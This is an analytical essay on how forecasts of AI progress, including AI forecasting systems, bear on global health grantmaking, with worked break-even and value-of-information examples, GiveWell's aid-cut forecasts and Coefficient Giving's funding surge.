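The contrast between the fields may also matter for health. AI systems improved faster than forecasters expected at tasks people can do on a computer, while hydrogen plants and carbon-capture machines, which someone has to finance and build, fell behind forecasts. Turning an AI-designed molecule into a vaccine and getting it to children involves both kinds of work. Two climate technologies are a small sample, but I take them as a mild warning against assuming that surprises in AI will produce equally large surprises in malaria deaths.

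Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that such rules suit many of the questions, which were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's, but there was no evidence that it beat extending the trend.

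The main job in forecasting life after AGI is to judge whether a trend will break, and a good record on questions where trends continued doesn't show that someone can do this. The tournament also doesn't help us choose between optimists and pessimists about the long run, because the correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero.

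Most of the AI questions above measure ability, but revenue is closer to a measure of economic effects. The crowd's revenue forecast was also too low. In early 2025, the nine people who had answered Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024) expected the three companies to have combined yearly revenues of $17.5 billion by the end of the year. The middle half of their forecast ran from $11.1 billion to $28.3 billion. The actual total was about $30.5 billion. An outcome just outside the middle half is not surprising on its own, but it is consistent with Todd's finding that forecasters also underestimated AI over the following period.

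The Our World in Data project should eventually be the best test for our purposes, because it covers health, poverty and farm animals as well as technology. So far it has produced less evidence than its designers hoped. Metaculus does not appear to have published overall scores for the 2023 and 2025 forecasts. It annulled the results for both years on its question about the disease burden from lead exposure, and a forecast on the infectious disease question closed before its result was available. Disease figures are estimates from statistical models, and researchers revise them. Anyone writing a question about malaria should therefore name the source and edition of the data that will settle it, and specify what happens if the source changes its methods.

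In the project's written comments, the professional forecasters expected a global recession in 2023, which made some of them more pessimistic about poverty. The world economy grew by about 3 percent that year. They were looking only one year ahead, at a subject with plenty of data and official projections. Their comments about 2052 include scenarios in which AI eliminates poverty and scenarios in which it makes poverty worse, and we can't tell from their record so far which to believe.

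### Which questions are worth asking?

Forecasters often choose questions because they are interesting. *‘Five Years After AGI’ Focus Week happening over at Metaculus* describes the themed week that began the site's series, with questions ranging from the share of people in poverty to whether AGI would undermine nuclear deterrence. Such questions matter in themselves, but a funder can't wait for the answers and would rather know which events in the next few years would reveal most about the later outcome.

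In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a method for finding these events. A conditional tree begins with an ultimate question and works back through earlier events that would make the outcome more or less likely. They illustrate this with a person's risk of infection. Learning that the person is vaccinated halves the risk, and learning that they have also been exposed to the virus multiplies it by 3.5.

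The team interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters for about an hour each. The ultimate question was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Interviewees gave a probability, then named events that would change it substantially. Each event had to have at least a 10 percent chance of happening, sometimes assuming that an earlier event in the tree had happened. The team promised $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the best questions. It turned the suggestions into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds.

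McCaslin and colleagues call the expected change in belief the value of information. It depends on both the size of the change and its probability. As an invented example, suppose a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance that malaria will kill fewer than 30,000 people in the DRC in 2035. The table shows three events that might change this estimate.

| Event | Chance it happens | Estimate if it does | Estimate if it doesn't | Share of uncertainty resolved |
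|---|---|---|---|---|
| A much better vaccine enters Phase III by 2029 | 40% | 51% | 16% | 14% |
| A near-perfect vaccine wins approval by 2028 | 1% | 80% | 29.5% | 1.2% |
| A system passes Metaculus' tests for AGI by 2030 | 50% | 33% | 27% | 0.4% |

A simple way to calculate the last column is to square each change in the estimate, weight it by its probability, and divide by the variance of the original forecast. For the Phase III event:

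[(0.4 × 0.21²) + (0.6 × 0.14²)] ÷ (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.14

The near-perfect vaccine would change the forecast most, but it almost certainly won't arrive by 2028, so the forecaster expects to learn little from asking about it. The arrival of AGI is very uncertain, but in this example it changes the forecast by only three points either way, perhaps because the forecaster doubts that anything invented after 2030 could reach Congolese children by 2035. Another forecaster might give very different numbers, and the exercise would then show what the two disagree about and when they could expect to find out who was right.

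In the study, the team compared 13 of its interview-based questions with 10 of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview-based ones were nine times as informative on average, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.025). Nine of the 13 scored higher than all 10 popular questions. The best one, about AI causing large numbers of deaths and governments failing to respond effectively, would remove about 6.3 percent of the uncertainty. The best popular question would remove 0.28 percent, and one about AI matching human intelligence 0.14 percent.

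That last figure means these eight forecasters thought that if they found out whether machines had matched human intelligence, they would learn almost nothing about the outcome they were predicting.

The ninefold gain should be discounted somewhat, because it is based on the answers of only eight people, all superforecasters who were relatively sceptical about the danger. They gave some of their answers in under a minute. The popular questions were not designed to predict extinction, so they would be expected to do worse than questions written for that purpose. The comparison covered only 13 of the 75 interview questions, so we can't infer from it how informative a typical one is. For questions that resolve between 2050 and 2070, the average gain was elevenfold but could have been due to chance.

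A deeper limitation is that the method measures how much people expect to change their minds, not how much they actually will. The team suggests checking this when the first questions resolve in 2030. The links in a tree also don't have to be causal. If a vaccine entering Phase III is partly a sign that donors have become more generous, it can be an excellent indicator of fewer deaths without being their main cause. Such an indicator is acceptable as an early warning, but a funder who wanted to reduce deaths would also need the causal model.

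McCaslin and colleagues recommend trying the method in other fields, with shorter interviews and only one or two questions from each interview. For malaria, the interviewees would be trial managers, regulators and vaccine manufacturers, along with a few AI researchers. Six interviews might produce ten questions, and would cost little compared with a grant of $276 million. The original study concerned an outcome in 2100 that nobody has ever observed, but malaria deaths are recorded every year, so the interviewees could at least reason from past vaccines and campaigns.

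### Can AI do the forecasting?

Suppose a funder wanted forecasts of deaths from malaria, tuberculosis and HIV in 45 African countries, for five different years and under three scenarios of AI progress. A person spending five minutes on each of these 2,025 forecasts would need about 169 hours, and the answers would probably contradict each other. AI systems could produce all of them in an afternoon and repeat the exercise every month.

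AI systems are now good enough at forecasting for this to be a serious option. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasters. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, they had won by about 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion using a separate benchmark that the institute runs.

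Choosing the right bots still matters. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the summer comparison, and a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by about 12 points. Adding more AI forecasters does not necessarily make the combined forecast more accurate, because many of them use the same few models and are likely to make the same mistakes. For the same reason, reciprocal scoring between two copies of one model would be nearly useless.

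There is also a dispute about what ForecastBench measures. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the market price before they answer. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the results for the 527 forecasters on the benchmark in August 2026. Among those with enough resolved market questions to judge, 442 scored worse than the price they had seen, and none clearly beat it. The superforecasters' median was one of the two that came closest, so failing to beat the price is not a weakness specific to AI. But it means that a system could do well on these questions mostly by copying the price. Forecasters of infectious disease five years after AGI have no market price to copy, only the opinion of 14 people.

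The bigger gap in the evidence is on long-range forecasts. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* covers 297 questions about events between January and May 2026, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. An AI system can answer many questions like this by finding recent news and extending a trend. Forecasting the DRC in 2035 requires judging which trends AGI would break. We can't test that by asking a 2026 model to predict 2026 as if it were 2016, because its training data already includes what happened. We would have to train a capable model only on text from before 2016, or wait to see whether today's long-range forecasts turn out to be right.

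For now, AI could be more useful in keeping a large set of forecasts consistent. Human forecasters often give inconsistent answers to related questions. A list of related forecasts in Metaculus' *Before the first year in which GWP growth exceeds 30%* estimates about five years between AGI and a year in which the world economy grows by more than 25 percent. Yet the forecast for average growth five years after AGI gives a 75 percent chance that it will be below 11.6 percent. Different people answered the two questions at different times, perhaps with different ideas of AGI, and an average might not show a late surge in growth. Still, a funder who relied on both numbers would be planning for two quite different economies. An AI system could find such conflicts across thousands of questions and ask the forecasters which answer they want to keep.

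A funder could also forecast the early steps between research and fewer deaths, because those forecasts can be scored soon. For example, it could ask whether a given malaria vaccine trial will finish enrolling patients by June, or whether the DRC's next bed net campaign will start on time. If it asks such questions at horizons of three months, one year and three years, it will learn how quickly both people and machines become less accurate as they forecast further ahead. The Our World in Data project already has forecasts one, three and ten years ahead from the same group of people. Its ten-year questions, including the one on infectious disease, are due to resolve after 2032.

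## What can a funder do when the forecasts disagree?

A funder can score forecasts about trial enrolment and bed net campaigns within a few years, but it has to make grants in the meantime. Many grant decisions don't require an agreed forecast. The funder may only need to know whether a probability is above some threshold. It may also find a grant that is acceptable whichever forecaster is right, or postpone part of the decision until there is more evidence.

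In this invented example, a health funder can spend a fixed sum either on delivering existing products, such as bed nets, or on building capacity to run clinical trials in Africa. The table shows how much good each would do, in arbitrary units.

| | Slow AI progress | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Trial capacity | 2 | 6 | 40 |

Delivering existing products does slightly less good if progress is rapid, because new products would have saved some of the same children. But trial capacity does little good if progress is slow, because there are few new products to test.

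### The break-even probability

The economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave average probabilities of 38.6 percent to slow progress, 47.4 percent to moderate and 14.0 percent to rapid. The expected values are therefore:

Delivery = (0.386 × 10) + (0.474 × 10) + (0.14 × 8) = 9.7

Trial capacity = (0.386 × 2) + (0.474 × 6) + (0.14 × 40) = 9.2

Delivery wins narrowly. The break-even probability is the chance of rapid progress at which the two grants would be equally good. To find it, we keep the ratio of slow to moderate progress fixed. If progress is not rapid, trial capacity is worth 4.2 units on average, or 5.8 less than delivery. If progress is rapid, it is worth 32 more. The break-even probability is then:

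5.8 ÷ (5.8 + 32) = 15 percent

Two advisers who put the chance of rapid progress at 3 and 12 percent don't need to resolve their disagreement, because both should choose delivery. If their estimates are 12 and 18 percent, the disagreement matters because the second adviser should choose trial capacity instead. The middle half of the economists' estimates ran from 7 to 20 percent, so economists from the same survey could reasonably recommend different grants. A funder who accepts the LEAP panel's average of 23 percent should choose trial capacity.

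If trial capacity were worth only 20 units under rapid progress, perhaps because regulators could not keep up with the results, the break-even probability would rise to 33 percent. At least three quarters of the economists would then choose delivery, and so would a funder who used LEAP's average. Halving that one estimate raises the break-even probability by 18 percentage points, more than the gap between the economists' lower and upper quartiles. A funder in this position might learn more from people who run trials than from another survey about AI.

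### What would an answer be worth?

Information is worth paying for only if it could change the decision. Suppose the funder thinks trial capacity is equally likely to be worth 20 or 40 units under rapid progress, for an average of 30. The table shows how much settling one question before choosing would raise the expected value of the funder's choice.

| Question settled in advance | With the economists' probabilities | With LEAP's probabilities |
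|---|---|---|
| Which scenario will happen? | 3.1 units | 4.2 units |
| Is trial capacity worth 20 or 40 if progress is rapid? | 0 | 0.7 units |

With the economists' probabilities, the funder would choose delivery if it had no further information. If it knew the scenario, it would switch to trial capacity whenever progress was going to be rapid. Switching would gain an average of 22 units and would happen 14 percent of the time, so knowing the scenario is worth an average of 3.1 units. Learning only how useful trial capacity would be is worth nothing, because delivery is the better choice whether trial capacity is worth 20 units or 40. Trial capacity would have to be worth about 44 units to change the decision.

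With LEAP's probabilities, the funder would choose trial capacity, for 10.4 units. If it then learned that the true figure was 20, it would switch to delivery and gain 1.4 units. There is a 50 percent chance of this, so learning the figure is worth 0.7 units, or about 7 percent of the grant's value. On a $10 million grant, the funder could spend up to about $700,000 on a study that settled the question.

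No one can give the funder a reliable answer about AI in 2030, so a study of trial capacity is more realistic, even though its value in the table is lower. Coefficient Giving has offered up to $100,000 for a related project, a map of which stages of drug development AI could speed up and which would become bottlenecks. By this calculation, such a map could be worth much more than its price to one funder and be useless to another considering the same two grants.

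### Choosing without trusting the probabilities

A funder who doubts that anyone can give a meaningful probability of rapid AI progress can use robust decision making, a method that researchers at the RAND Corporation developed for long-range planning. It starts with a proposed plan instead of a forecast. Analysts test the plan in many possible futures, look for the conditions in which it does badly, change it to reduce the damage, and test it again.

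One measure of damage is regret, which is how much less the chosen option achieves in a scenario than the best option would have. If the funder chooses delivery and AI progress is rapid, it gets 8 units instead of a possible 40, so the regret is 32. The table adds two options. One is to split the money equally, and its values are calculated by assuming that half the money does half the good. The other is to build trial sites in clinics that also treat patients and test existing malaria products, so the sites are still useful if AI progress is slow. The values for this option are also invented.

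| Option | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Expected value | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 10 | 10 | 8 | 9.7 | 8 | 32 |
| Trial capacity | 2 | 6 | 40 | 9.2 | 2 | 8 |
| Half each | 6 | 8 | 24 | 9.5 | 6 | 16 |
| Shared clinics | 5 | 7 | 34 | 10.0 | 5 | 6 |

Cautious rules can recommend opposite grants. Of the two original grants, delivery has the better worst result, but trial capacity has the smaller maximum regret. A funder with a duty to help a minimum number of people every year would care more about the worst result, while one that mainly fears missing a historic opportunity would care more about regret. Neither rule uses probabilities, but both depend on which scenarios the analyst includes. Adding a scenario in which a war closes all the trial sites makes trial capacity look worse under both rules, however unlikely the war is.

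Shared clinics have the highest expected value because they fix the trial plan's main weakness, idle sites, and give up only a little value if progress is rapid. They also reduce the break-even probability to 13 percent. Someone could easily invent numbers that made shared clinics look worse, so a real funder would have to ask trial managers whether the design could work. The method is useful because it leads a funder to ask that question, whereas arguing over whether the chance of rapid progress is 14 or 23 percent does not.

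### Splitting the money

When half the money does half the good, splitting it between two grants can't have a higher expected value than giving it all to the better one. In the example, splitting lowers the expected value by about 0.25 units compared with funding delivery alone, which is a small loss given that it triples the result if progress is rapid.

But the best opportunities usually come first. If the first half of the money spent on either grant does 60 percent of the good, an equal split is worth 0.6 × (9.7 + 9.2), or about 11.3 units, which is more than giving everything to either grant. The split is better as long as the first half does a little over 51 percent of the good. When two grants are nearly equal in value, even slightly diminishing returns are a reason to fund both.

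The argument fails if a half-funded project is much less than half as useful as a fully funded one. A trial network with half its budget may be unable to run a Phase III trial. Several funders could avoid this by each paying for a whole project, as long as they know what the others are funding.

### Signals agreed in advance

A funder can also make part of its decision later. Suppose it pays for delivery now and faces the same choice again in 2028. It picks an early sign of rapid progress to watch for, such as AI running most of a vaccine laboratory's work without help. Suppose also, again with invented numbers, that the sign has a 70 percent chance of appearing by 2028 if progress is going to be rapid, and a 15 percent chance if it isn't.

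Starting from a 14 percent chance of rapid progress, the probability that the sign appears is:

(0.14 × 0.70) + (0.86 × 0.15) = 22.7 percent

If the sign appears, the chance of rapid progress rises to 0.098 ÷ 0.227, or 43 percent. If it doesn't, the chance falls to about 5 percent. Suppose trial capacity started in 2028 is worth only 25 units under rapid progress, because it will be ready later. The break-even probability is then about 25 percent, so the funder should switch from delivery to trial capacity only if the sign appears. This rule has an expected value of 10.6 units, compared with 9.7 for always choosing delivery and 7.1 for always choosing trial capacity.

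The rule would be worth following even though more than half of its alarms would be false, but it works only if the funder can act in time. The funder should ignore the sign if capacity started in 2028 would be worth less than about 16 units under rapid progress. Projects with long lead times, such as training regulators, may therefore have to begin before the evidence is good.

The agreement should name the measure, the threshold, the date and the resulting change in funding. Conditional trees, which rank early events by how much they would change a forecast, can help find candidates. Writing the rule down makes it harder for staff to explain away evidence that threatens their programme. It also lets grantees plan for the change.

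### GiveWell's forecasts of aid cuts

In early 2025 the US government halted much of its foreign aid, and GiveWell had to make grants without knowing how much of that aid would return. That March, it collected forecasts from 11 outside experts, 25 superforecasters working for the company Good Judgment, its own research staff and users of Metaculus (GiveWell, 2025). It also had the AI model Claude make forecasts from notes of GiveWell's conversations with partners.

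| Forecasters | US health aid spent in fiscal year 2026, as a share of 2024 | Global Fund pledges for 2026–28, as a share of the $18 billion requested |
|---|---|---|
| Outside experts | 52% (20–85%) | 59% (33–85%) |
| Superforecasters | 52% (18–73%) | 83% (63–105%) |
| GiveWell staff | 36% (10–80%) | 66% (43–80%) |
| Metaculus | 71% (63–91%) | 79% (67–94%) |
| Claude | 68% | 82% |

The brackets show the full range of answers for the experts and staff, an 80 percent interval for the superforecasters, and the middle half of the forecast for Metaculus, where only four or five people answered each question. GiveWell concluded that large cuts were plausible, and it put little weight on any single number.

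The superforecasters' work cost $144,000, which GiveWell and Coefficient Giving split equally. In its note on the contract, GiveWell gave only a 20 percent chance that the forecasts would lead to at least one different grant decision by March 2026. Its $72,000 share therefore came to $360,000 for each decision it could expect to change. GiveWell's average grant in 2025 was about $3.2 million, so a changed decision would have to make a grant of that size about 11 percent better to repay the cost. That seems a reasonable gamble, and other organisations could use the forecasts for free.

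In *Forecasting the Future of Global Health Funding*, a GiveWell podcast recorded in June 2025, Elie Hassenfeld, who runs GiveWell, and the researcher Alex Cohen expected world health aid to fall by about a third from about $60 billion a year. They guessed that a tenth of the total, $6 billion, went to programmes at least 20 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's benchmark, and that these would lose about a quarter of their money. That would leave these programmes short by $1 billion to $2 billion a year. At the time, GiveWell was granting about $350 million a year, and its minimum for funding a programme was ten times the benchmark.

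Taken literally, this was an argument for doubling the funding bar at once and doing twice as much good per dollar, but Cohen gave several reasons not to. The gaps might be smaller than expected, or the governments of poor countries might fill them, as Nigeria had begun to do with a promise of $200 million. GiveWell would need time to investigate unfamiliar programmes, and some programmes might be too disrupted to use new money. If GiveWell raised the bar and the gaps never appeared, it would have turned down good grants for nothing. Cohen and Hassenfeld preferred to hire more researchers, study HIV programmes that the United States had previously covered, and review the evidence every month.

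The bar then fell instead, to eight times the benchmark by early 2026 and six now, mainly because GiveWell expects to have more money. GiveWell had asked for forecasts of how much governments would give, but not of how much private donors would give, which also affects the bar.

GiveWell also made grants that could work whether or not US money returned. For some programmes, it promised to cover payments the government might fail to make. The programme continues either way, and if the government pays, GiveWell can spend the money elsewhere. GiveWell also made a month-by-month grant in Cameroon for seasonal malaria chemoprevention, which gives young children preventive drugs during the months when malaria spreads most. According to GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 20* (2025), guarantees kept malaria campaigns on track, while the US government restored some malaria funding and cut other areas more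 deeply. In 2025, GiveWell made 25 grants worth about $53 million, or 13 percent of its total, to meet urgent needs created by the cuts.

### How accurate were they?

The Global Fund raised $12.64 billion (The Global Fund, *Global Fund Board Welcomes Final Eighth Replenishment Outcome of US$12.64 Billion*, 2026), which was 70 percent of its request. GiveWell's staff came closest, forecasting 66 percent. The experts' forecast was 11 percentage points too low and the superforecasters' was 13 points too high, but the result was within every group's range.

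Good Judgment's *Superforecasting Global Health Spending* (2025) has separate forecasts for how much US health aid Congress would provide and how much of it the government would spend. The superforecasters' median forecasts were that Congress would provide 65 percent of the 2024 level and that the government would spend 80 percent of that, which gives the 52 percent in the table. They gave only a 10 percent chance that Congress would provide more than about 91 percent of the 2024 level.

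Congress gave the State Department's global health programmes $9.416 billion for 2026, according to the Global Health Council. That was 6 percent less than the year before and $5.6 billion more than the president had requested. Health Policy Watch reports a 24 percent fall, comparing almost the same figure with $12.4 billion in 2024 and 2025, but the $12.4 billion appears to include other accounts. The median forecast was too low on either comparison.

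Devex found, however, that the State Department committed only about $4.7 billion in new foreign aid of all kinds in the second half of 2025, roughly a fifth of the usual amount. *Controversy, Secrecy And Suffering After Year One* (Cullinan, 2026) describes massive unspent funds in the first year of the new US health strategy. The superforecasters may therefore have been too pessimistic about Congress and too optimistic about how much of its money would reach clinics. If those errors cancelled out, a forecast of spending alone would have looked accurate despite both.

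The forecasts also came after the cuts had begun. Conrad, the alternative-protein grantmaker, thinks the larger failure came earlier, in 2023 and 2024, when health and climate funders could see a roughly 50 percent chance of a second Trump presidency and mostly failed to prepare for it. A break-even calculation in 2024 would have needed only that probability and a rough estimate of the damage. AGI is harder to forecast, because an election has a known date and an undisputed winner. Even with those advantages, the experts who forecast health aid two months after the inauguration gave answers ranging from 20 to 85 percent.

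### Preparing for AGI

In an essay published in August 2026, Conrad puts the chance of AGI within one to six years at 50 percent or more, and is about 70 percent confident in some version of the essay's argument. For the practical advice, Conrad assumes only a 25 to 60 percent chance of transformative AI within five years. Conrad recommends that funders make more grants that would still be useful if AGI came soon, and look for new projects that would, in that case, do 10 to 100 times as much good as their usual minimum. Conrad also recommends following AI news closely enough to recognise a turning point, and using AI to do far more research on each grant.

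A project that helps only if AGI arrives, but then does ten times as much good as the funder's minimum, breaks even at a 10 percent chance of AGI. If it does 100 times as much, a 1 percent chance is enough. Even a sceptic about timelines could then agree with Conrad, so the argument depends much more on whether such projects exist than on timelines. Conrad doesn't name one. The essay's concrete example, regulatory work on cultivated meat, is sensible but comes with no estimate of the gain.

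One early commenter, emillindberg, thought the strongest part of the advice was that grantmakers don't have to correctly predict when AGI will arrive if they choose projects that are valuable on both short and long timelines. Another, Dicentra, objected that people who accept such short timelines should consider working on AI itself, an objection Cook had also faced. Conrad agreed, but expected most grantmakers to stay in the fields they know, and had written the advice for those grantmakers.

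Coefficient Giving's call for proposals is a larger attempt at the same thing. It opened in June 2026, accepted applications until August 21, and offers $10 million to $30 million in total. The call gives no probabilities for its scenarios, which range from very rapid medical progress to job losses in poor countries. It invites proposals that bet on different outcomes, which amounts to a mixed portfolio.

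The projects suggested in the call vary in how much they depend on AGI. Better tax collection and cheaper clinical trials that use existing government or mobile-phone data would be useful in almost any future. A plan for a global institution to share AI's benefits with the poor makes sense mainly if those benefits are enormous. The call excludes ordinary uses of AI as a tool in health or education, and catastrophes on the scale of human extinction, which another of Coefficient Giving's programmes covers.

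Coefficient Giving does not appear to have announced any grants from the call by early December 2026. It publishes only selected grants, as a comment in a discussion started by Dalva points out, so it may have made some. Even at $30 million, the call would equal 3 percent of the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving has set aside for GiveWell's recommendations this year.

### Why did funding surge?

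That $1 billion is part of a rapid expansion. By the middle of 2026, GiveWell had committed more than $400 million, nearly as much as in all of 2025, and it expected to approach or pass $1 billion by the end of the year. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) attributes the growth partly to a research team that has doubled in two years to 79 people, a search for larger grants, and the lower funding bar, which may add about $90 million of grants this year. Aid cuts directly explain only a small part of the growth, since about $50 million of the grants so far in 2026 respond to urgent needs the cuts created.

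Coefficient Giving gives three reasons for spending faster. The main one is that it expects more money in future. A secondary reason is that transformative AI might reduce the need for aid. The third is that Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of its funds, has long preferred to spend sooner. None of these reasons is a forecast that AI will cure malaria or any other disease.

Much of the expected money does seem to come from AI. The July announcement attributes it only to "extremely volatile assets", but Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) predicts that the AI boom will drive a surge of new philanthropy. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that share listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. According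 to the discussion Dalva started, Coefficient Giving's main backer, Dustin Moskovitz, also confirmed that it is raising its 2026 budgets "across all categories". Expected wealth would explain such a broad increase, but a forecast about disease would not.

Forecasts of how much of the money will reach global health are also uncertain. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) describes this amount as the product of three numbers: the value of the assets, the share that goes to philanthropy soon, and the share of that philanthropy that goes to global health and wellbeing. If donors spent a tenth of Ransohoff's $370 billion each year and gave 5 percent of that to global health, it would receive $1.85 billion a year. If all three numbers were half as large, it would receive about $230 million a year, and if all three were twice as large, almost $15 billion.

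A break-even calculation shows what this uncertainty means for the decision to spend now. Coefficient Giving has halved its own bar for global health, so that it will now pay up to $100 to save a year of healthy life, where it previously stopped at about $50. It estimates that the new bar is equal to about 4.5 times GiveWell's benchmark. Suppose GiveWell's bar would fall from six to 4.5 if the new money arrived, and return to eight if it didn't. The last dollar GiveWell spends today does 6 units of good. If GiveWell saved it, the dollar would later do either 4.5 or 8. Ignoring interest, spending now is better if the chance that the money arrives is above:

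(8 − 6) ÷ (8 − 4.5) = 57 percent

If there is also a 10 percent chance that transformative AI makes the saved dollar worthless because nobody needs it, the break-even probability falls to 38 percent. AI's effect on poverty could therefore matter a lot to the decision, even though it comes second on Coefficient Giving's list. These bars are guesses about the future, so the calculation can't show how much each reason contributed to the $825 million increase. The ranking, the reference to volatile assets and the surge in other causes all suggest that expected wealth accounts for most of the increase.

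Another argument for spending early doesn't depend on either forecast of the bar. Charities need time to hire staff and expand into new regions, so funding them now could help them use more money later. Coefficient Giving has also invited proposals for new funds, each with one manager responsible for solving a particular health or development problem. It offers $200,000 to $10 million to develop an idea and $10 million to more than $50 million to begin work at scale.

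The two AI-related reasons for spending now are likely to fail together. If AI progress disappoints, AI companies' shares may fall and the new donors may never appear, while poor countries will still need aid. Coefficient Giving accepts that the money may not come. Some of its early spending has already gone to the $276 million grant for nets in the DRC, of which it is paying $212 million. Those nets would still protect children if the AI boom ended. The loss would come from the weakest grants in the surge, those at six times the benchmark, because they used up money GiveWell could later have spent at eight times.
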